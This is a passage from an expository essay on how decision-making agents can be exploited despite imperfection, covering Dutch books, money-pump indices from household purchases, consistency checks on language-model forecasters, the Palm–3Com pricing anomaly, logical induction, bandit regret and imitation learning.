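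In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek raises a more basic objection to using the sure loss to measure how good beliefs are for making decisions. His example is Joshua, an agent who knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time. Joshua correctly gives heads a probability of 20%, but he gives tails 20% as well. A trader can buy a \$1 ticket on each outcome from him for \$0.40 in total and collect \$1.00 however the coin lands. The nearest coherent beliefs are 50% and 50%. As Joshua moves towards them, his sure loss falls steadily to zero. His inaccuracy also falls, with his Brier score (the sum of the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes) dropping from 0.68 to 0.50 whichever side comes up.

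Yet taking the shortest way to coherence can make Joshua's decisions worse. Konek offers him a choice between two bets. The first gains 3 points on heads and 4 on tails, while the second loses 1 point on heads and gains 6 on tails. Given the coin's true chances, the first is worth 3.8 points and the second 4.6. Joshua takes the second if he relies on his 20% for heads, but he switches to the first once that figure rises above one third. The shortest way to coherence would therefore leave him 0.8 points worse off on average. He should instead keep his 20% for heads and raise tails to 80%. Moving halfway there, to 20% and 50%, reduces his sure loss exactly as much as moving halfway along the shortest route, to 35% and 35%, but it gives a better expected Brier score (0.41 against 0.545, where lower is better).

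This matters for exploitation because an opponent may also know the coin's bias. Konek compares an agent that says 20% and 79.4% with one that says 50% and 50%. Only the first is open to a Dutch book, which earns a trader \$0.006 for each pair of \$1 tickets. But a trader who knows the bias can sell the second agent a ticket on heads for \$0.50 and pay out only \$0.20 on average. His average profit is \$0.30, fifty times as much, but it isn't guaranteed, since he loses \$0.50 whenever the coin lands heads.

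Staffel doesn't offer her result as advice on how to revise any particular belief, and Konek wants to amend her argument rather than reject it. He proposes replacing the sure loss with a measure of how far an agent's choices fall short of the best ones, averaged over the decisions the agent is likely to face or cares about. Incoherent beliefs do badly by this measure too, because for any incoherent set, some coherent set is guaranteed to guide action better. But a single adjustment is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and decisions only if the measures of accuracy and decision quality are similar enough, and Konek leaves open how often they are.

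### What shoppers could lose

Economists have used people's actual purchases to measure how much they could lose by choosing inconsistently, without needing to ask for their probabilities. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends the amount of money a trader could pump out of a consumer as a useful measure of how far the consumer is from maximising a stable utility function. The best-known application is *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011).

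Their index measures how much a trader could gain from a household's inconsistent choices, as a share of what the household spends. Suppose a household buys six packs of coffee and four of cereal in a month when coffee costs \$3 and cereal \$2. The next month the prices are swapped, and it buys four packs of coffee and six of cereal. It spends \$26 each month, although the basket it chose in the other month would have cost only \$24. The first choice therefore suggests that it prefers the first basket, and the second choice suggests the opposite. A trader could buy each basket in the month when it costs \$24 and sell it to the household in the month when the household pays \$26. His profit would be \$4 on \$52 of spending, an index of 7.7%. Longer cycles work in the same way.

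Echenique and colleagues used checkout records for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for contradictions between two, three or four periods. Of the 494 households, 396 had at least one contradiction, but the typical index was only about 6% of food spending, or \$12.80 at the average monthly spending of \$213. Few households had a median index above 10%. Smaller, older, poorer and less educated households tended to have more severe contradictions.

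The 6% is the typical size of a contradiction when one occurs. It doesn't mean that these households were losing 6% of their food budget, since many of the 325 pairs of periods compared for each household contained no contradiction. The contradictions may not even be real, because the records contain shelf prices and shoppers sometimes used coupons. The researchers therefore tested whether errors in the prices could explain the results. When they used the spread of coupon discounts as the size of the error, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was perfectly consistent. They acknowledge that their test is biased towards that conclusion, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistency in only about 5% of the cases.

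Changing tastes would also look like inconsistency, though a family that wants more ice cream in summer isn't wasting money. Echenique and colleagues checked for seasonal changes in taste and found no sign of them. The average index for ice cream against all other food was 1.52% between summer and winter, and 2.16% between winter and spring.

A low index is weak evidence of good decisions. When the researchers simulated households that divided the same budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves. These random shoppers were far more consistent by this test than real ones, even though their choices reflected no preferences. The choice of measure also matters. The economist Sydney Afriat's older index measures how much wasted spending one must tolerate before the contradiction disappears. It counts only the step in a cycle with the least waste, while the money pump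 index adds up the waste at every step. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which Afriat's index registers almost no inconsistency and theirs approaches 100%.

To collect the \$12.80, a trader would have had to know in advance what a household was going to buy at each set of prices, store the food until the prices came round again, and persuade the household to buy from him at the shelf price, all for less than the profit. Echenique and colleagues call him "a fictional character" and take no position on whether such traders exist. The calculation is also hard. With 26 periods there are about $4.4\times10^{25}$ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues stopped at cycles of four periods. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that the mean or median index is computationally hard to calculate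 in general. This is more of a problem for economists than for a trader, who needs only one profitable cycle.

### Betting against language models

Language models make this kind of search much easier, since anyone with access can ask them thousands of related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in this way, some of them in several set-ups. The original questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold or were generated from news articles, and all concerned events that happened after the models' training data ended. A program turned them into logically related sets, such as a question and its negation, and put each question to the model separately so that it couldn't simply make its answers match. Most of the models answered 5,000 sets, covering ten rules of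 probability.

The measure of inconsistency is again a trader's guaranteed profit, but the betting works differently. The model's probabilities serve as opening prices in an automated market, and the price moves as the trader buys. If the trader moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p_1$, he earns $\log p_1-\log p_0$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p_1)-\log(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't. For an event with probability $a$ and its negation with probability $b$, his best guaranteed profit is

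$$V(a,b)=-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

If the agent assigns 60% to each event, the trader moves both prices to 50%. He loses 0.182 on whichever event happens and gains 0.223 on the other, for a sure profit of 0.041. If the agent assigns 51% to each, the profit is 0.0004. The inconsistency is a tenth as large, but the profit is a hundredth as large. With fixed-price tickets, the profit would have been a tenth as large. Prices that respond to trades therefore strongly protect an agent that is only slightly inconsistent.

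Paleka and colleagues counted a set of answers as a failure if the profit was at least 0.01, which is about the profit available when a model assigns 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, which they call one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed often. The table shows its failure rates on four of the ten rules. It also shows the correlation between the size of the inconsistencies and the Brier score, across the forecasters that did no worse than random guessing. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

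| Rule | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A and B" fits the probabilities of A and of B | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) times P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

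Some of the failures were large. On questions from the forecasting sites, o1-mini's average violation of the negation rule was 0.07, the score a model would get if it gave 63% to both an event and its opposite. A minority of bad cases probably accounts for much of that average, since 42% of the sets passed and the measure is especially sensitive to probabilities near 0 or 100%.

Across all ten rules, inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 for questions from the forecasting sites and 0.49 for the news questions. Consistency may therefore be useful for judging forecasts about events that are years away, but some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on a general knowledge test also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 respectively. The researchers had few forecasters to compare, and they warn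 that the pattern may not hold for later ones.

They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by removing its inconsistencies. Their program asks a small model, GPT-4o-mini, several related questions, works out the trader's best bets against the answers, and adopts the trader's prices as its own forecasts. This made the model more consistent on the rules the program used, but it didn't reliably help on other rules or improve accuracy. The researchers point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly.

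No model in this study lost money, because none was trading. A trader could collect the profit only from a model whose owner had authorised it to bet at its stated probabilities, without a margin, on both sides of the same question. The model's answers would also have to stay the same until the trader had placed all his bets, and a model may well give 48% on one run and 50% on the next. The models date from 2024 and developers have since released far more capable ones, so o1-mini's failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. The study tested only models' beliefs, but Paleka and colleagues suggest similar tests for models that make decisions, which would look for circular preferences instead of mismatched probabilities.

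A program wrote the related questions, submitted them to the model and computed the bets, so finding contradictions no longer requires a shrewd trader. A model's owner can run the same program before an adversary does, but GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that fixing violations of the rules the owner tests may not reduce violations of other rules.

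## Can an agent be far from ideal and still leave nothing for others to take?

Share prices are a good place to look for large errors that nobody can exploit, because thousands of people search them every day for errors they can profit from. The efficient market hypothesis, the standard theory of such prices, makes two separate claims, that the market is hard to beat and that a share costs what it is really worth. If Anyone Builds It says the word "efficient" encourages people to confuse the two, and suggests that "inexploitable prices" would have been a better name.

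The second claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe what a share is worth. An economist who thinks technology shares are too expensive compared with oil shares may have the wrong theory of risk. The test is much easier when the same asset sells at two different prices on the same day, since at least one of them must be wrong.

### A company worth less than nothing

Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, describe a case of this kind. In March 2000, 3Com, a maker of networking equipment, sold the public about 5% of Palm, its hand-held computer subsidiary. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. The 3Com share also included a stake in the rest of 3Com, which was profitable and held more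 than \$10 a share in cash and securities.

Palm closed at \$95.06 on its first day of trading. Each 3Com share came with 1.525 Palm shares, worth \$145, but closed at only \$81.81. These prices implied that everything else 3Com owned was worth minus \$63 a share, or minus \$22 billion. Newspapers reported this the next day, but the implied value was still negative on the 47th day of trading. Lamont and Thaler found five other clear cases among 18 similar share sales between 1996 and 2000.

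The obvious response is to buy 3Com and short Palm, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them, and returning the same number later. At the first day's closing prices, a trader who bought 100 shares of 3Com and shorted 150 of Palm would have received about \$6,000 up front. 3Com would later have given the trader the Palm shares needed to repay the loan, and the trader would have kept the 3Com shares. On paper, a strategy of this kind earned an average of 10% a month.

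In practice, hardly anyone could borrow the shares. The institutions that controlled much of Palm's stock had generally agreed not to lend it straight after the sale, and borrowing shares was slow and expensive even later. On March 17, Palm traded at \$55.25, but a trader who used options to mimic a short sale until November would in effect have sold at only \$39.12. With Palm valued at the price implied by six-month options, the rest of 3Com was worth \$1.56 a share that day instead of minus \$16.26, so the free profit had disappeared. Lamont profited from a few remaining gaps in the option prices, but he and Thaler suspect that a few million dollars of trading would have closed them.

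The mistake was expensive for the people who made it, as Palm shares lost 61% of their value between the first day's close and the eve of the hand-out. Only investors who already had Palm shares to sell, such as those who had bought at the offer price of \$38 on the first morning, could easily take advantage.

Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, deny that the prices were wrong. Public investors could lend their Palm shares for a fee, which reached 60% a year in the paper's data, but 3Com couldn't lend the Palm shares it held. If a share costs \$100 and its owner expects to collect \$28 in fees before the hand-out, the share is worth only \$72 without the fees, and 3Com's Palm shares should be valued at that lower figure. 3Com's board could also cancel the hand-out. The paper cites a count of 84 cases in which a parent company seemed to be worth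 less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30% of them, the prices never came into line, for reasons such as a takeover or a cancelled plan.

This explains why nobody corrected the prices better than it explains why anybody bought Palm. When a short seller borrows a share and sells it, the buyer becomes its new owner, so somebody always holds each share without lending it. Lamont and Thaler had already pointed out that, at the peak, \$2.5 billion worth of Palm shares belonged to people who were earning no lending fees. Cherkes and colleagues reply that these people may have doubted that the hand-out would happen. But on March 17 they could have used options to buy the equivalent of a Palm share for 23% less, and the options didn't depend on the hand-out. Many of Palm's buyers were probably making a mistake. Both sides agree that nobody else could easily have profited.

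### Being right too early

Palm's price at least had a deadline for coming into line with 3Com's. Without a deadline, a trader can be right that a price is wrong and still lose money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two contracts to deliver the same German government bonds, one selling for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one, and puts down 6,500 marks in deposits. If both prices move to 242,500, she makes 2,500 marks on each contract. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange immediately demands another 5,000 marks. If she can't find the money, she has to close the trade at a loss, even if the prices later converge as she expected.

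Most people with the skill to make such trades also use other people's money. Their clients can't judge the trades, so they go by results and may withdraw their money after a loss. Shleifer and Vishny's model shows how this affects prices. Suppose an asset is certain to be worth 100 in the end, but only specialist traders know this. Ordinary investors are too pessimistic and put only 70 into it. The specialists add the 20 they manage, which makes the price 90. Then the ordinary investors become more pessimistic and put in only 60. If the specialists' clients leave their money where it is, the price falls to about 77. If the clients withdraw enough that the fund shrinks by 2% in total for every 1% it loses on the asset, the price falls to 72 and the specialists have only 12 left to invest.

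The specialists therefore put less money into the asset when it is certain to gain 39% than they did when it was certain to gain 11%. Their clients are acting reasonably, since they can't tell bad luck from incompetence. Hedge funds whose contracts restrict withdrawals recover faster after a bad year, which is consistent with withdrawals being part of the problem. The model implies that the largest errors can be the safest from correction, even though they offer exploiters the most profit.

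Companies make another kind of mistake that outsiders can't profit from. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had regarded as a blunder for years. Those investors couldn't profit by selling the shares beforehand, because the price already allowed for the blunder, or by correcting it, because they didn't run the company. The price can be efficient relative to investors even when the company's decisions aren't. The same could be true of an AI system that managed a warehouse. Any visitor might notice that it was wasting 10% of its budget, but only the owner would gain from fixing this, and nobody else would profit from the waste.

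### Beliefs that no fast trader can beat

By the standard of ideal rationality, everyone can be exploited on questions of mathematics. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows logically from every other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent would have to be certain of it without doing the calculation. A bookmaker who has looked up the digit can offer anyone who is less than certain bets that they are sure to lose.

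*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this with a standard that a computer can meet. As with the election tickets, a reasoner's probabilities serve as prices, but now the reasoner prices every mathematical claim and sets new prices each day. Anyone can buy or sell shares at these prices, and a share is worth \$1 if its claim is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process keeps producing proofs.

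A trader, in this theory, is a rule that takes the day and the prices so far and works out what to buy and sell. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only rules that run in polynomial time, which means that the computing time needed on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A trader exploits the reasoner if the set

$$\left\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ consistent with }D_n\right\}$$

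has a lower limit but no upper limit. Here $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, $D_n$ is everything proved by day $n$, and $\mathbb{W}$ is any way of labelling claims true or false that fits those proofs and the basic rules of logic. The expression $\mathbb{W}(\ldots)$ is what the trader's cash and shares would be worth if the labels were correct. An exploiter can therefore lose only a limited amount but can win without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

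A reasoner that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever fails this test. A trader can buy one share a day, risking a limited sum until the proof appears and gaining a guaranteed 50 cents a day after that. The trader doesn't need a proof of the claims it buys. Suppose someone can prove that at least one of two claims is true, though neither is provable by itself. Ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, cost \$5 and are worth at least \$10. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, if a market paid out only on proof, its prices would only reflect how provable each claim was. Valuing the shares in every consistent world instead makes the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%, even if neither is provable.

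Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can carry this out. Their algorithm works through a list of all the polynomial-time traders, limits each one's losses to a budget, and combines them into a single large trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Each day it looks for prices at which the large trader can make almost nothing. Traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change for such prices to exist. Otherwise a claim that amounted to "this claim's price is below 50 cents" could have no stable price, because traders would rush to buy it at 49 cents and to sell it at 50.

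Several other good properties follow if a reasoner is inexploitable in this sense. Its probabilities become coherent in the limit, and it learns patterns long before it can check them. For example, if a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner learns this even when no general proof of it exists. For large enough $n$, it is confident on day $n$ that the program's output for input $n$ is one of those three numbers, even if running the program would take far longer than $n$ days.

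All of these guarantees concern the long run, so a logical inductor can make bad mistakes for a very long time. If we changed a logical inductor's price for "1 + 1 = 2" to 50 cents for the first million days, it would still satisfy the definition. A trader who bought one share a day would make \$500,000, which is a finite profit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computer program can take an arbitrary provable claim and give a date after which every logical inductor, or even one particular logical inductor, will be nearly certain of it.

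The algorithm's construction shows how weak a finite limit can be. The twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of \$10, gets a weight of $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. Suppose the combined trader never gains more than \$1 in total. The budgets ensure that all the other traders together can lose at most \$2 of the combined trader's money, so the twentieth trader's weighted gains can't exceed \$3. Someone who used the same strategy at full size would trade about a billion times as much, so the argument only limits their winnings to about \$3.2 billion.

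There is also no protection against a trader with more computing power. Take digits of pi so remote that no polynomial-time trader can do better than guess. A logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7. A trader who can compute the digits buys a share at 10 cents whenever the claim is true, which happens about one time in ten, and sells one at 10 cents whenever it is false. The average profit per digit is

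$$0.1\times\$0.90+0.9\times\$0.10=\$0.18,$$

and it never dries up, because the reasoner has no way to learn what this trader knows. Even so, 10% is the best price anyone could set without computing the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. It matters here because it proves that a machine can be wrong about infinitely many questions without letting a large class of opponents make unlimited profit from it.

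### The best an agent can do with what it has

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a similar standard for an agent that faces an endless series of choices. Each time, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. The theory compares it with a set of hypotheses, which are quick programs that also recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

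- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent keeps testing it, and can reject it only if its rewards in those tests fall further and further short of its promises.

Suppose a hypothesis predicts that following it will earn 10 points a round, while the agent expects 5 from its usual choice. If following the hypothesis earns only 3, the agent can test it less and less often but must never stop. An opponent who controls what happens in the tests could therefore keep causing small losses forever, though the average loss per round can shrink towards zero. The agent also doesn't have to consider hypotheses that take too long to compute, so the standard offers no more protection than logical induction against someone with a much faster computer.

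For a machine $M$ and an environment $E$, Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program is

$$\ell^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell\in L_M}V(\ell,M,E),$$

where $L_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run and $V$ is the expected utility of running a program on that machine in that environment. Unlike the two theories above, bounded optimality takes full account of early mistakes. An error in the first minute lowers $V$, and a program that would do better over the agent's whole life has a higher $V$ even if it learns nothing in the limit.

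A bounded-optimal program, the best available for its machine, can still be completely exploitable. Suppose a machine that plays rock-paper-scissors has no source of random numbers. Whatever program it runs, an opponent with a copy of the code and a faster computer can work out its next move and win every round. A better program would not prevent this, because the fault is in the machine. If the machine never faces such an opponent, the fault may never lead to a loss. To judge whether the program is safe, its owner therefore has to consider who will play against it, as well as whether it is the best available.

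### Somewhere between random and perfect

How far people are from ideal rationality depends on how one measures it. Suppose a scale runs from 0, for someone who acts at random, to 1, for someone with the same goals and unlimited computing power. The second person could work out new medicines from published research, become rich and admired by selling them, and design machines to take care of everything else. On this scale, even a very successful human life would probably score barely above 0.

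Another measure is how likely a person's behaviour would be by chance. If walking to a door takes twenty steps, with one right and one wrong way to take each, someone who moved at random would get there about once in a million attempts. An ordinary day of walking, eating and talking involves thousands of such choices, and people get most of them right. By this measure, people's behaviour is very far from random, even though it is also far from perfect.

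Neither measure is much help in predicting whether a particular rival can exploit someone. A swindler and his victim would both score close to zero on the first measure, and the swindler succeeds because he knows slightly more about the one thing he is selling. If the victim became a thousand times better at getting what she wanted, she might still score close to zero, but the swindler probably couldn't cheat her.

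A score of zero also isn't enough to determine whether others can exploit an agent. A uniformly random rock-paper-scissors player scores zero by definition, but no opponent can expect to win points from it. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each offer also scores zero, and anyone can sell it pebbles at a dollar each until it runs out of money.

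## How many mistakes does an agent make when it learns by trial and error?

Suppose an agent must learn by trial and error which of two buttons is better. One gives a point 60% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but the agent doesn't know these rates. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with several levers. In such problems, "exploitation" means pressing the button with the better record so far, and "exploration" means pressing the other one to learn more about it. This sense of "exploitation" has nothing to do with opponents.

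Pressing the 60% button every time earns an average of 600,000 points in a million tries. Each press of the other button earns 0.1 points less on average, so the agent's average regret, its shortfall against the best fixed action, is a tenth of its number of wrong choices.

An agent that never explores can do very badly. Suppose it presses each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average. There is a 20% chance that the 60% button fails on its first try while the 50% button succeeds. The 60% button's average is then 0, and the 50% button's average can never fall back to 0, so the agent never presses the better button again and loses 100,000 points over a million tries. An agent that picks a button at random 10% of the time avoids this, but it keeps wasting some of those random tries on the worse button.

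| Rule | Average wrong choices in a million tries | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose at random | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Try each button once, then follow the better average | at least 200,000 | at least 20,000 |
| Follow the better average, but choose at random 10% of the time | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| Lower bound of Lai and Robbins | about 680 | about 68 |

### The least regret a learner can expect

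The last row comes from a theorem that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985. For two options with all-or-nothing payoffs, the version in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) amounts to

$$W(n)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\ln n}{D(a,b)},\qquad D(a,b)=a\ln(a/b)+(1-a)\ln\big((1-a)/(1-b)\big).$$

Here $W(n)$ is the average number of wrong choices in $n$ tries, $a$ is the payoff rate of the worse option, $b$ is the rate of the better one, and $\gtrsim$ means "at least, approximately, once $n$ is large". $D(a,b)$ measures how much evidence each try of the worse option provides that its rate isn't $b$. For the two buttons it is 0.0204. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, and $13.8/0.0204$ is about 680 wrong choices. The agent therefore chooses wrongly in less than 0.1% of its tries and loses about 68 points.

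The logarithm comes from how much testing the worse button needs. After $n$ presses, its record is typically about $e^{-0.0204n}$ times as likely to come from a 60% button as from a 50% one. After 680 presses, this is about one in a million. With a million tries, wrongly dismissing a good button would lose so many rewards that the agent can't accept a much higher risk, but further testing would lose more rewards than it saves. Extending the run to ten million tries adds only about 113 wrong choices.

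The number of mistakes is a poor guide to how many points the agent loses. If the buttons gave a point 50% and 51% of the time, the formula would give about 69,000 wrong choices in a million, a hundred times as many as before. Each would lose only a hundredth of a point on average, so the total loss would be about 690 points.

The theorem applies to agents that do reasonably well whatever the payoff rates are. An agent that always presses the left button has no regret if the left button happens to be better, but does badly otherwise. Two well-known methods achieve the bound in the long run. KL-UCB calculates the highest payoff rate each option could plausibly have, given its record, and picks the option with the highest result. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible rate for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. Both methods occasionally return to an option they have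 rarely tried, because an option with a short record could still plausibly have a high rate.

*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) points out that the bound is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as the number of tries grows without limit. For 100 tries, the formula gives 226 wrong choices, which is impossible. It also assumes that the payoff rates never change. After 500,000 tries, an agent that follows the formula presses the worse button only about once in 10,000 tries, so if the rates then swapped, the agent could take a very long time to notice. Nobody in this example is trying to mislead the agent, but an opponent who controlled the payoffs might.

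### When the first few tries go badly

An agent with the lowest possible average regret can still occasionally do terribly. Fan and Glynn (2021) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that, for many kinds of payoff, the probability that such an agent's regret exceeds $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$, so regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. For KL-UCB with the two buttons, the probability falls roughly as $x^{-1.32}$, so regret ten times as large is about 21 times as rare.

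The usual cause is early bad luck with the best option. If the 60% button does badly at first, the agent judges it worse and seldom presses it again, so its poor record takes a long time to improve. The unlucky streak needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of tries. Overrating the 50% button for equally long would take far more luck, because the agent would keep pressing it and its average would have to stay too high throughout.

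Regret can grow much faster when the agent's assumptions are slightly wrong. If a designer tunes KL-UCB for payoffs that vary by a certain amount around their averages, but the best option's payoffs vary more than that, average regret can grow as a power of the number of tries. If the difference is large enough, it grows almost in proportion to that number. Fan and Glynn propose exploring more than the minimum. When the agent's assumptions are right, exploring twice as much makes the probability of regret above $x$ fall at least about as fast as $1/x^2$, but it also raises average regret.

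Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend this analysis to a much wider range of payoffs. They illustrate why this matters with clinical trials, where an algorithm with the lowest average regret could give many patients an inferior treatment after a few unlucky results.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A wrong press loses the agent a fraction of a point and doesn't change the buttons. But an agent in the real world may have options it can try only once. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that can't rule out any environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This requirement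 is modest, since an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

Even so, they prove that such an agent is certain to be either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is "incapacitated", in their sense, if it has permanently lost any real opportunity to destroy itself. A person or an autopilot in that state would have lost most normal abilities.

The proof starts with an agent that tries some course of action 50 times with bad results and then gives it up forever. In some computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, the 51st attempt would bring the maximum reward for the rest of time. The agent would fail to be asymptotically optimal in that environment because it never makes that attempt. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying everything, including whatever could destroy it. If each attempt has a 1% chance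 of being fatal, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The proof assumes that the agent's actual environment doesn't offer near-maximum rewards forever.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

An ideally rational agent doesn't have to try everything. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. The agent can take a safe action that gives half a point at each step, or a risky action that gives nothing before some unknown date and a full point from then on. At the start, it assigns a 25% chance that the date has already come and a 50% chance that it never will. If each step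 counts for 10% less than the one before, trying the risky action once is worth an average of 0.5875 points a step, so the agent tries it. But if it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455 points a step, less than the safe action's half point. The agent therefore never tries again, even if the risky action starts giving points at step 101. It may lose half a point a step forever without having made a mistake by the standard of ideal rationality.

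The theorem doesn't give a date by which the agent will be destroyed. A designer can also avoid its conclusion by giving up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot, so its exploration is only as safe as the mentor. The agent is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so, and the probability that it defers falls towards zero over time. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. In a simple simulated environment, it outperformed both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

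### Small errors over long tasks

A program can also learn by copying an expert, which avoids the dangers of exploring. But Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, found that the program's regret can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a program copies a human driver and errs in 0.1% of the situations the driver meets. Its first error may take the car somewhere the driver never went, where the program has no example to follow and is more likely to err again.

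*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple calculation for a program that never recovers. With an error rate of $\epsilon$, the first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the task has $H$ steps, this error spoils the remaining $H-t+1$, so the average number of spoiled steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1).$$

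With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a program that never recovers from its first error gets an average of about 5 steps wrong in a task of 100 steps, but 368 in a task of 1,000. If it recovered from each error immediately, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. A low error rate on single steps can therefore be misleading when an agent has to take hundreds of steps in a row.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) propose a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The program drives, and the expert labels each situation it encounters with the right action. The program then trains on all the examples collected so far and drives again. If the expert could recover from the program's errors within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.,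 DAgger outperformed earlier methods. DAgger doesn't help if a single error ruins everything that follows, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concludes that in the worst case it is no better than plain copying.

Trial and error has some of the same benefit as DAgger, because the agent trains on the situations that its own errors lead to.

### Situations that almost never come up

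An agent learns little from its own experience about situations it rarely meets. Suppose a game program makes a fatal blunder in only one kind of position, which comes up in one game in ten million. If the program trains on ten million games, there is a 37% chance that the position never comes up. Even if it does, one loss among ten million games will probably have almost no effect on the program's training. More random exploration isn't a complete solution because, as Cohen and colleagues note, there may always be even rarer events to discover.

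This program blunders 10,000 times less often than one that makes a fatal blunder in one game in a thousand. But an opponent who can steer the game into the rare position where this program blunders will beat it every time.

Low regret is therefore weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. An agent's average results depend on how often each situation came up, and an opponent may be able to change that. The opponent would first have to find the position, though, and waiting for it to come up would take about ten million games on average.

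How long such a blunder lasts depends on whether the agent is still learning. Developers often train a program and then freeze it before anyone uses it. The developer then bears the losses from exploration, often in a simulation where they do no harm. The user gets a program that no longer tries inferior options just to learn about them, but any remaining mistake is permanent. An agent that presses each of the two buttons 100 times and then freezes its choice has about an 8% chance of settling on the worse one, which would lose it 100,000 points over the next million tries. With 1,000 presses of each, that chance falls to a few in a million, and the agent loses only 100 points during training.

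An agent that keeps learning can correct its mistakes, but it has to explore while people are relying on it, and an opponent may be able to influence what it learns. If the agent has stopped learning, an opponent can't mislead it this way, but can exploit any mistake they find until somebody retrains it.

### How well do language models explore?

Language models combine the two. Their weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed while people use the model, but the model can still adapt to results in its prompt. This adaptation, called in-context learning, lasts only while those results stay in the prompt.

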